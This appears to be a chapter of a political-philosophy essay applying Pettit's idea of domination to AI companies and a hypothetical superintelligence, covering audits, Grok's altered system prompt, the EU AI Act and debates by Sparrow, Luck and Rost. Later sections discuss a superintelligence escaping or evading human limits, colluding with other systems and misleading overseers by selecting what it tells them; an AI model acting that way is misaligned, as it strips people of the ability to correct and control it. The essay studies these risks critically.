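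A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that misusing a system once would bring its controller a gain of 10, and that he would pay a penalty of 100 if he had to answer for it. If he cares about nothing else, he will refrain when the penalty he can expect is at least as large as the gain. With *p* as the chance that he has to answer for it, this means:

p × 100 ≥ 10

So he will refrain only if *p* is at least 10%. But he will be punished only if all four steps succeed. If each has an even chance, independently of the others, that will happen in only about 6% of cases (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so he can expect to gain by misusing the system.

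A legislature could respond by doubling the penalty to 200. With a 6.25% chance of having to pay it, the controller would expect to lose 12.5 by misusing the system, which is more than he would gain. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and judges who are unsure what happened will be reluctant to ruin it. If the chance of detection is zero, no penalty is large enough. A law against something that nobody can detect leaves people with impunity in practice, so it does not end domination.

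Many controllers would behave well without the threat of punishment, but when outsiders cannot easily see how control is used, they also find it hard to tell which controllers these are.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose people are 90% confident that a controller is honest. An honest controller never misuses the system, while a dishonest one would misuse it at some point during the year. The year ends, and nobody has caught this controller misusing the system. How much that should reassure people depends on how good they are at catching misuse.

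Imagine 1,000 such controllers, of whom 900 are honest. If outsiders detect misuse 80% of the time, they will catch 80 of the 100 dishonest ones, and the other 20 will have clean records. A controller with a clean record then has about a 98% chance of being honest (900 out of 920). If outsiders detect misuse only 5% of the time, 95 of the dishonest ones will have clean records, and that chance falls to about 90.5% (900 out of 995). People then learn almost nothing from a year without detected misuse, since 90% of all the controllers were honest to begin with.

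Watching for longer helps only slowly. If the chance of detecting misuse is 5% each year and the years are independent, people would have to watch for about 32 years to learn as much as they would in one year with an 80% chance of detection. If the same blind spot hides the misuse every time, they would never detect it, however long they watched. The calculation also assumes that a dishonest controller acts within the year. One who is waiting for an election, or for a rival to become vulnerable, will have a clean record until then, however closely people watch him.

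If outsiders see very little, a well-meaning controller can't show that it is well-meaning, because its users have nearly the same evidence they would have if it were a competent cheat. This is bad for the controller as well as for its users. Pettit quotes Hobbes's remark that "reputation of power is power", which applies to companies that can't prove their innocence. If people suspect that a company reads their private messages, some will write more carefully, even if the company has made it impossible for its staff to read anything. An honest company therefore has good reason to want inspectors.

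Visibility also affects how much good character can achieve in Pettit's theory. In the 1996 paper, Pettit argued that whether it matters if a power holder is a saint depends on the kind of saint. If the holder merely happens to have harmless inclinations, other people are as much at his mercy as ever. But if he accepts a code of honour or aspires to virtue, and recognizes that others may rebuke him when he falls short, they can quote his own standards against him. He then no longer has complete impunity, and his domination is somewhat less intense.

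This gives character more weight than Pettit's strict 2012 position does. It gives a company some credit for publishing its principles, because doing so invites people to hold the company to them. But people can't rebuke a company for a breach they never hear about, so the credit depends on what outsiders can see.

### Grok's instructions

Outsiders did catch a misuse of this kind in May 2025. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, an AI company founded by Musk, and it answers questions on his social network, X. Like other chatbots, it follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation and that users don't normally see. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects, including baseball.

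xAI explained in a statement that someone had made an unauthorized change to the system prompt early that morning. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. According to the company, it broke internal policies, and whoever made it had got round the usual review. The statement did not name the person.

Users noticed the change because it was clumsy. If the new instruction had applied only when someone asked about South Africa, each user would have received one plausible answer to a question they had actually asked. To detect the change, someone would have had to ask Grok the same questions before and after it and compare the answers.

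xAI did everything else itself. It traced the change, judged it by its own policies and chose the remedy. Its account may well be accurate, but users had no means of checking it. They couldn't tell whether anyone senior had approved the change, or whether subtler changes had gone unnoticed before.

After the May incident, xAI promised to stop employees from changing Grok's prompt without review and to have a team monitor its answers around the clock. It also started to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Anyone can now read the published instructions, compare them with earlier versions and object to a line that favours a politician or a product. Someone who made the same kind of change to a published prompt would be much more likely to be discovered.

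Publishing the prompt still leaves a lot hidden. Readers of the GitHub page can't confirm that the live system uses the text they see. More importantly, the prompt is only one influence on a chatbot's answers. During training, a company can reward a model for preferring some answers to others, which leaves no written instruction for the public to read. It can also control which web pages the model consults, or screen replies before users see them. If a company wanted to slant its chatbot and knew that people read the prompt, it would do better to slant the training, much as some officials in Olken's audited villages seem to have switched to safer kinds of favouritism.

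Publishing its prompts makes xAI easier to watch, but nobody outside the company can make it keep them public or change a line they dislike.

### Promises that a company can take back

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, has published a policy since 2023 on how it will handle dangerous capabilities in its models. The policy included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and nobody will be safer. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

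This argument is serious, because a company that promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do may just let them take the lead. Whether Anthropic was right to drop the pledge depends on how its rivals would have behaved, which is hard to know. But the pledge, however sincere, was clearly a form of self-restraint. Anthropic wrote it, would have decided whether its own safeguards were adequate, and could remove it when it became burdensome.

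The company's pledge was at least public self-restraint. As Pettit's 1996 argument would lead us to expect, anyone could read the pledge, see that the company had removed it, and criticize the company by its own earlier standard. Outsiders would have been worse off if the company had left the pledge on its website and privately decided to ignore it.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed, among other things, that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could learn things that no published document contains, such as how staff trained a model, why they changed it, or which internal tests it failed. If they were competent and free to speak, they could greatly raise the chance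 of detecting misuse.

As long as the arrangement depends on a pledge, however, the company can decide whom to admit, what to show them, and when to dismiss them. An evaluator who hopes to stay may hesitate to publish something embarrassing. The arrangement would be more of an external check if the company could not dismiss evaluators for their findings, and if the evaluators reported to someone with the power to order a change.

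In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) describes how Facebook set up its Oversight Board in 2020 as a kind of supreme court for content decisions, and eventually provided more than $200 million for it. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting or warning the board. Stanger concludes that when a company sets up the body meant to oversee it, the company also controls that body's remit and lifespan, an arrangement she calls "oversight cosplay".

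That is a little unfair to the board, which could overturn Facebook's decisions about particular posts and so gave some users a new remedy. But Stanger is right about its limits. Like the judges who enforced the nobles' code, the board could apply rules to individual cases, but it had no power to stop their authors from writing new ones.

### Accords, audits and laws

Governments have also begun to watch AI developers, though the first American arrangements gave them little power over the companies. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Associated Press, the companies agreed to "self-police" their work. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor might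 learn a lot, but a company that disliked the audit could ignore it and risk only bad publicity.

Stanger describes an earlier American scheme that is voluntary and secret. By her account, an executive order of June 2026 invites companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain new models before release. The National Security Agency, an intelligence service, decides which models qualify, and the tests are classified. Officials circulated the detailed terms among a handful of companies in August and do not intend to publish them.

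If this is accurate, officials may learn a lot about a model, but the public would not know what it was tested for, whether it did badly, or whether an official asked for a change. People also could not tell whether a requested change made the model safer or kinder to the president. Secret review may restrain the companies, but it also gives the reviewers a power that nobody outside can observe. That power should also worry republicans, who ask who checks the state. Stanger compares the scheme to China's, in which a state agency reviews models and settles the real terms privately with favoured companies.

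Stanger also objects to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for an industry standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Developers would submit their models to it for testing, and passing would eventually be required for release in the United States. She sees this as another case of an industry overseeing itself. But the stockbrokers' body answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency that can reject its rules, and brokers can't leave it and keep trading with the public. An AI body with a similar agency above it would be a real check on any single company, though perhaps a weak one when the large companies all want the same thing.

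Her other objection is harder to answer. Such tests examine a model before release, but much of a company's power over users lies in what it does afterwards. A model could pass every test for deception or for helping with weapons, and the company could still change the model's instructions the following week.

An audit law, such as the one in Illinois, at least removes the developer's choice about whether to be audited. A company that no longer wants audits has to persuade legislators, in public, to repeal the law, or persuade Congress to override it. How much the audits reveal depends on who picks and pays the auditor, what the auditor may examine and who reads the report. Finding a problem doesn't necessarily fix it, so somebody must also have the power to act on a bad result.

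The European Union has gone further. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

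For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest possible fine is €600 million. By the earlier calculation, that fine would deter a misuse worth €60 million only if the company expected at least a 10% chance of having to pay. The fine would achieve little unless the Commission used its powers to look inside.

| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who can compel a change | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
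| xAI's published prompts | The public sees standing instructions | xAI | xAI |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | The public could read the promise | Anthropic | Anthropic, which did so in 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators see what the company shows them | The company | The company |
| White House Accord | An external auditor sees what the company allows | The company | Any company, by ignoring it |
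| US review before release, as Stanger describes it | Security officials see the model early, and the public sees nothing | Nobody, while it stays voluntary | The company or the president |
| Illinois's audit law | Auditors see what the law entitles them to see | The state can compel the audit | State legislators or Congress |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can demand documents and access | The Commission, subject to the courts | EU legislators |

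The first four rows describe self-restraint, because the company can undo each measure by itself. The American review brings in outsiders, but the company can decline to take part. Only the last two arrangements bind a company that has changed its mind, and only the EU's clearly lets officials order changes to a model as well as an examination of it.

Even the EU's powers depend on people willing to use them, and a Commission that feared a trade dispute with Washington might not be. People outside Europe cannot vote for the European Parliament and have no claim on the Commission. They may benefit when a company responds to the Commission by making the same change everywhere, but the company can also limit the safer version to Europeans.

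### The case for secrecy

AI companies have legitimate reasons not to disclose everything to the public. One is security: a company that explained exactly how its chatbot recognizes requests for help with a biological weapon would teach people to disguise them. Stanger, who wants much more openness, accepts that companies can't responsibly offer the most dangerous capabilities to anonymous strangers. A second reason is that training methods are expensive to develop and easy to copy. A company that had to publish them would have less reason to invest in them, because its rivals would benefit.

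Rules and tests can also stop working once people know them in detail. A website owner who knows how a search engine ranks pages will write pages to suit the formula. A developer who has seen the questions in a safety test can train a model to answer them well without making it safer in other respects. This is the best argument for keeping the American tests classified, and it applies equally to an independent auditor's tests.

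These are all reasons against telling the public everything, but they are much weaker reasons against allowing any inspection. Tax inspectors read a firm's accounts without publishing them, and bank examiners see loan details that would be useful to the bank's competitors. An inspector of AI systems could likewise examine training records and confidential instructions and publish only a conclusion. The EU's AI Act follows this model by requiring officials to protect the trade secrets they come across.

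Confidential inspection can do much to solve the honest controller's problem. If inspectors detect misuse 80% of the time and always report it, a clean report raises people's confidence in the controller from 90% to about 98%, although they have seen nothing themselves. But they need a reason to trust the inspectors. If there is an even chance that the inspectors would keep quiet about misuse they found, the effective detection rate falls to 40%, and a clean report raises confidence only to about 94%.

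It therefore matters who the inspectors are. Stanger once thought universities were the obvious choice to govern AI systems. She changed her mind because leading universities increasingly depend on AI companies for computing power and research credits. She would rather give the job to civil society, including public libraries, and have universities supply technical expertise. Libraries have the independence she wants, but few librarians could search a model for a hidden bias. They would have to rely on experts, many of whom would come from the same universities or the AI companies.

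Using more than one inspector may be more realistic than searching for a perfectly independent one. If two inspectors work separately and each has a 40% chance of finding and reporting a misuse, there is a 64% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). A clean report from both raises confidence that there was no misuse to about 96%. As with the tenant's five judges, this works only if they would not both keep quiet for the same reason, so a company should not be paying both.

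Some checks don't depend on anyone's discretion. Stanger cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a system for running AI tasks on Apple's servers, as proof that an operator can show what software its machines are running without being able to read what users do on them. Grok's users could use a similar method to check whether the prompt on GitHub is the one in use. Someone would still have to test how the model behaves, because knowing exactly which model is running doesn't reveal what it learned in training.

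The arguments for secrecy apply to test questions, training methods and the details of safeguards, but hardly to the existence of an inspection, the powers of the inspectors or a company's refusal to let them in. If the American government published the terms of its review and kept only the tests classified, an adversary would learn very little, and the public could at least notice if the reviews stopped.

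## Whether a benevolent superintelligent system would dominate people

Auditors and inspectors check the people who run software, but some researchers expect that software will one day have aims of its own and surpass people at nearly every kind of thinking, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls superintelligence. Unlike an algorithm without a will, a system with aims could interfere with people intentionally. If nobody could stop or punish it, it would have the same kind of power as a slaveholder, even if its makers had managed to make it benevolent.

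### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said that once computers got control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about this have looked for ways to make such a system friendly, so that it would keep caring about human interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even if they succeeded, people would be unfree.

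Sparrow starts from Pettit's definition of domination, under which even a friendly system can dominate people, because domination depends on what the system can do rather than what it wants. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could get round any limit people tried to put on it, which is why they care so much about its wishes. But if only its wishes kept it from interfering, people would be doing as they liked by its permission. Sparrow writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets." A dog may have the run of the house, but its owner can shut the door at any time.

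A friendly system might interfere with people only when this was good for them. Sparrow answers that a dictator who does the same is still a dictator, because his subjects can't resist when they disagree. The system might instead ask people what they wanted and carry it out, as an executive carries out a legislature's decisions. Sparrow partly accepts this, since people can often use AI as a tool for their own ends. But he thinks citizens are free under a government that listens to them only if they can also stop it when its reasons fail to convince them. As a last resort, he thinks, they must be able to overthrow it, which people could not do to a superintelligence.

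The argument depends heavily on that last claim, which Sparrow takes from the writers he criticizes. Intelligence alone doesn't give anyone power over others. A chess champion in a locked cell may outthink her jailers and still be unable to open the door. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence would always find a way out, though it might. Sparrow's conclusion therefore applies only to systems that have escaped human control or that people have put in charge.

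Sparrow also expects people to pander to the system, much as cats and dogs try to please their owners, and to have trouble making plans because the good treatment might end. These harms fit badly with the assumption that the system is reliably benevolent. Flattery would be pointless if the system could see through it and would treat people well anyway. People would have reason to pander only if they doubted the system's kindness, and that doubt is part of the practical claim that good intentions don't last. If the benevolence is certain, Sparrow has only the conceptual claim that living by permission is a loss of freedom even when the permission never ends.

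Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks AI research might produce a superintelligence has a strong reason to want that research to stop. He says he can't judge how likely a superintelligence is. He allows that people might have good reason to become a machine's pets in some circumstances, but thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

### Luck's comparison with God

Not everyone dislikes the prospect. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said that people want "to be the family pet" and have someone take care of them. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) explains why it matters whether Wozniak or Sparrow is right. Most people will board a plane despite a small risk of a crash, because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds. Likewise, if even a friendly superintelligence would be bad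 for people, they needn't calculate how likely it is to be friendly.

Luck reconstructs Sparrow's argument in four steps:

1. We should want to be free.
2. Anyone who should want freedom should also want to avoid domination.
3. Anyone who should want to avoid domination should hope that no friendly superintelligence ever exists.
4. So we should hope that none ever exists.

He concentrates on the third step, which is true only if a friendly superintelligence could interfere in people's choices in ways they couldn't control. He tests this by replacing the superintelligence with God, as conceived by the philosopher Richard Swinburne. Swinburne's God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, which Swinburne thinks implies perfect goodness. Sparrow's reasons then seem to apply to God as well. God's goodness doesn't give people any control over God's power, and they can't overthrow God or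 look God in the eye as equals. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist.

Luck expects many people to find this hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but would like to. He looks for a relevant difference between God and the machine and finds none, so he keeps the third step and revises the first. He suggests that people should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate them for the right reasons. He calls this being optimally free.

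Luck supports the revision with two imagined futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps humanity become rich and decadent, and people decide to protect their luxury by attacking any alien civilization that might rival them. In the first future, the system can't act against human interests, so humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the system can act against them, and it stops the attack. He thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the system dominates humanity in it.

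Luck therefore accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this must be bad. His position is closer to Sparrow's than their papers' titles suggest, since Sparrow admits that some benefits might justify the loss of freedom. They disagree about whether domination by the right kind of agent is regrettable at all, and Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be that kind of agent.

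The two futures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare an unchecked system only with one that must do whatever humanity wants. In a third future, the system could stop the attack, but a court of humans and aliens could overrule it. The aliens would be just as safe, and neither species would be at the system's mercy. Luck could answer that a court makes mistakes and a perfect agent, by stipulation, doesn't. But people would have to know that their agent was perfect, and a well-meaning controller finds it hard to prove its good intentions even when it is only a company.

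Luck also draws on the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children. Removing every chance for parents to misuse their power would also remove much of the intimacy and care that children need, so she asks only for the least dominating upbringing possible. Luck grants that adults are different and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. But parents' power is easier to justify because it ends when the child grows up, while people would never outgrow a superintelligence's power unless it chose to help them do so.

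Luck's comparison overlaps with a debate in the philosophy of religion, where *Divine domination* (Alimi, 2025) develops the problem. If God can do anything and answers to nobody, God seems to meet Pettit's definition of a dominator. Some theologians stress that God deals with people through covenants, which contain promises. By republican standards, though, any promise that nobody can enforce is only self-restraint.

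Swinburne's account of goodness gives a believer a better reply. On this account, God always does what is best, because nothing could lead a perfectly free and all-knowing being to do otherwise. A table of God's possible moods, like the one for the housemaid's employer, would therefore have no hostile column. People's options would stay open in every state of God's will that could occur, which is arguably enough to meet the robustness requirement. Price may have had this in mind when he said that subjection to God was the same as complete freedom.

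The reply is harder to apply to a machine. God's goodness, if there is a God, follows from God's nature, whereas a machine's goodness comes from engineers, who may have gotten it wrong and may be able to change it.

### A power to overrule that people can't use

People might try to keep a superintelligence in check by reserving the right to overrule it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that this right could be worth very little. He thinks political theories have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds, an assumption he calls cognitive comparability.

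Rost's test case is a fairly modest arrangement. A superintelligent system has authority over one matter, such as checking whether countries keep to a treaty, and human institutions decide everything else. Those institutions can suspend or dissolve the system's role and must renew its mandate at fixed intervals. He assumes the system at least tries to do its job, so the problems he finds don't depend on bad intentions.

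Rost compares the system with a central bank. Legislators may not follow all of the bank's reasoning, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and appoint a different one later. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still be strong. Rost argues that with a superintelligence, all the checks would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance for themselves. Better tools might let people inspect its reasoning, but this wouldn't help if no human could follow what the tools revealed.

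A right to overrule the system could become useless even if the system never resisted. Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions a year, of which 990 are sound and 10 are bad. A council can cancel any of them but can't tell which are bad, so it cancels one in ten at random. On average, it stops 1 bad decision and 99 sound ones. A sensible council would soon give up overruling the system, though it would still have the same legal power to do so.

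Even a little understanding would make the council much more effective. If it could spot half of the bad decisions and wrongly cancelled only 1% of the sound ones, it would stop 5 bad decisions and about 10 sound ones. That would be well worth doing if the bad decisions were disastrous.

Rost concludes that the usual republican remedies don't fit this case. Republicans can respond to an official who dominates people by reforming the office, narrowing its powers or replacing the official, but he says no reform of the office will remove domination that comes from the gap in ability itself. He therefore thinks republicans need a new theory of what it means to contest a decision by something far more capable than they are.

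This claims too much in two respects. First, as with the chess champion, a gap in ability becomes domination only if the system also has the means to interfere. Second, people can control a decision without judging it as well as an expert could. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can refuse an operation because she doesn't want it, as long as she understands roughly what the surgeon is going to do and the law makes him respect her refusal. Pettit's drinker likewise doesn't need to know more about alcohol than the friend who keeps his key.

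But the patient relies on the surgeon's description of the operation, which she can check with another doctor. If a superintelligence were the only source able to explain what was at stake, it could get the answer it wanted by choosing what to tell people, and misleading them would itself be interference. People would then need an independent source, but if Rost is right about the gap, no human source would be good enough.

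Rost suggests two partial remedies: confining a system to matters where people can judge the results, and having several systems check each other. The first would suit a system that forecast floods, since people can see whether a flood occurs, but not one that set policy for the next century. The second would work only if the systems were unlikely to side with one another. A group of superintelligences that wanted to act together might quickly become what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team.

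### Limits built into the system

Designers could instead try to build a system that is unable to interfere with people against their will. Sparrow's treatment of this idea is hard to follow. He says that a system guaranteed never to want to harm people would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. But he also says that people would remain free if the system's design made it impossible for it ever to want this. The two cases look the same by his own test, since either system could harm people if it wanted to.

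A republican can separate self-restraint from inability by asking whether the system could ever come to want to interfere. If it could, its good behaviour is self-restraint. Otherwise, it resembles Pettit's disabled power holder, whose neurosis prevents him from interfering. Sparrow doubts that something with such limits on its desires would count as an agent at all. Luck answers that a decent person can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes her less of an agent.

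Luck's example is convincing, but it raises a problem for republicans. If an inability to want something is enough to prevent domination, then a sufficiently decent person doesn't dominate others with respect to cruelties she could never want to commit. Deep enough goodwill would then protect people from domination, which republicans deny. To avoid this conclusion, they have to say that only an inability to act prevents domination, in which case a machine with unalterable good wishes would still dominate people.

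Rost describes several ways a powerful system might come to accept correction. The table sorts such limits by what would happen if the system came to want to interfere, and by who could remove the limits.

| Limit | If the system came to want to interfere | Kind of limit | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gives it a wish to respect people's decisions | It would interfere | Self-restraint | Its builders, or the system if its wishes can change |
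| It reasons its way to accepting correction | It would interfere | Self-restraint | The system |
| It can't form a wish to interfere | This could not happen | Disputed | Its builders, if they can retrain it |
| It has no access to the means of interfering | It would try and fail | Disability | Whoever controls its access |
| People can switch it off and it can't prevent them | They could stop it | External check | Whoever controls the switch |

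Rost thinks each route is unsolved or unpromising. Training a system to accept limits restates the problem of giving it the right aims. Nobody has shown how to build limits that a superintelligence could not evade, and a system too weak to evade them would not be the superintelligence the argument is about. He allows that a system's own reasoning might lead it to endorse correction, because keeping people's trust would help it govern. By republican standards that would be the weakest protection in the table, since the system could reach a different conclusion the next day.

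The last column matters as much as the third. If a neighbour's guard dog has merely learned not to bite, people walking past depend on its restraint. A lead makes them safe from the dog, but they then depend on the owner, who can let go. Similarly, a company that can switch off or retrain its system is an external check on that system, but everyone else may be protected only by the company's self-restraint. The company could use an obedient superintelligence to dominate them much more thoroughly than it could by itself.

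Builders could give up this control by fixing the system's aims for good, as a master gives up control by signing an irrevocable deed to free a slave. But the freed slave can then run his own life, while people would still be living with the system. Sparrow points out that the system's fixed idea of their interests might come to differ from their own. If nobody could correct the system, a small error in its original design would be permanent.

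People depend on the builders of a superintelligent system even if nobody can alter it, because they then have to rely on the builders having been right. If the builders can alter it, people remain dependent on them. The best republican option is probably to require several bodies to agree on any change, with some of them outside the company and answerable to the people affected. No single body could then change the system on its own, and a tenant is safer with five independent judges than with one for the same reason. Someone would still have to decide whose will counts as "people's will" when people disagree, and a company that settled this alone would be making a political decision for everyone.

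### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Its sources described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. On this view, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers if the cars prove safer.

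Mills linked this view to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had told the *New York Times* in a February interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives and safety are at stake, though he has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Executives at rival companies objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

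Amodei rejected the report the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said a constant theme of his essays was that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but argued that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

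He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He had mixed views on automating such tasks, because it could save many lives but might also destroy jobs or let AI improve faster than people could control. He did not want a single decision-maker to settle these cases. He also accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic.

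The report and the denial conflict less than they seem to, because Mills's anonymous sources described what some employees think, while Amodei was answering for himself. Readers can't tell how many employees share the view the sources described. Amodei's post did not discuss his February remark, but his distinction could explain it, since a person can want software to take over a dangerous driving decision without wanting it to make the law.

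Amodei's argument resembles the republican one because it doesn't assume that AI would govern badly. The distinction between governing and doing tasks is also sound, since a city that lets software time its traffic lights can take the job back and so keeps control. But the distinction becomes less useful when there are many such tasks. Rost describes how legislatures might hand over one subject after another because the system had done well with the last, and how a crisis might push it into matters that nobody had assigned to it. Each step could be democratic and sensible, yet people might end up unable to manage without the system.

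Something similar could weaken the builders' control. Amodei wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new leading models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* cites the company's stock-market filing as stating that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. That doesn't mean people have stopped supervising the work. But if they came to approve code they no longer understood, their power to reject it would be like the council's power to cancel decisions.

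In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026), a journalist and critic of the AI industry, argues that Amodei's democratic principles come in too late, because a democratic process would start by asking whether to build the technology at all. "No one voted for this," he writes, and he predicts, without offering evidence, that no public would. His complaint that Anthropic keeps control is stronger. Anthropic helped bring together about 1,000 Americans to propose changes to the principles it gives Claude, but the company decided whether and how to use them. By Pettit's standard, the participants had influence only as long as the company wanted them to have it.

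Lovely also quotes an interview from September in which CBS asked Amodei whether he would give the technology to the government. "I don't know about handing over," he answered, but he favoured oversight or joint governance by a group of elected governments, and said this would take years to arrange. He worried that one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company could. That is a good reason not to leave it with either one government or Anthropic.
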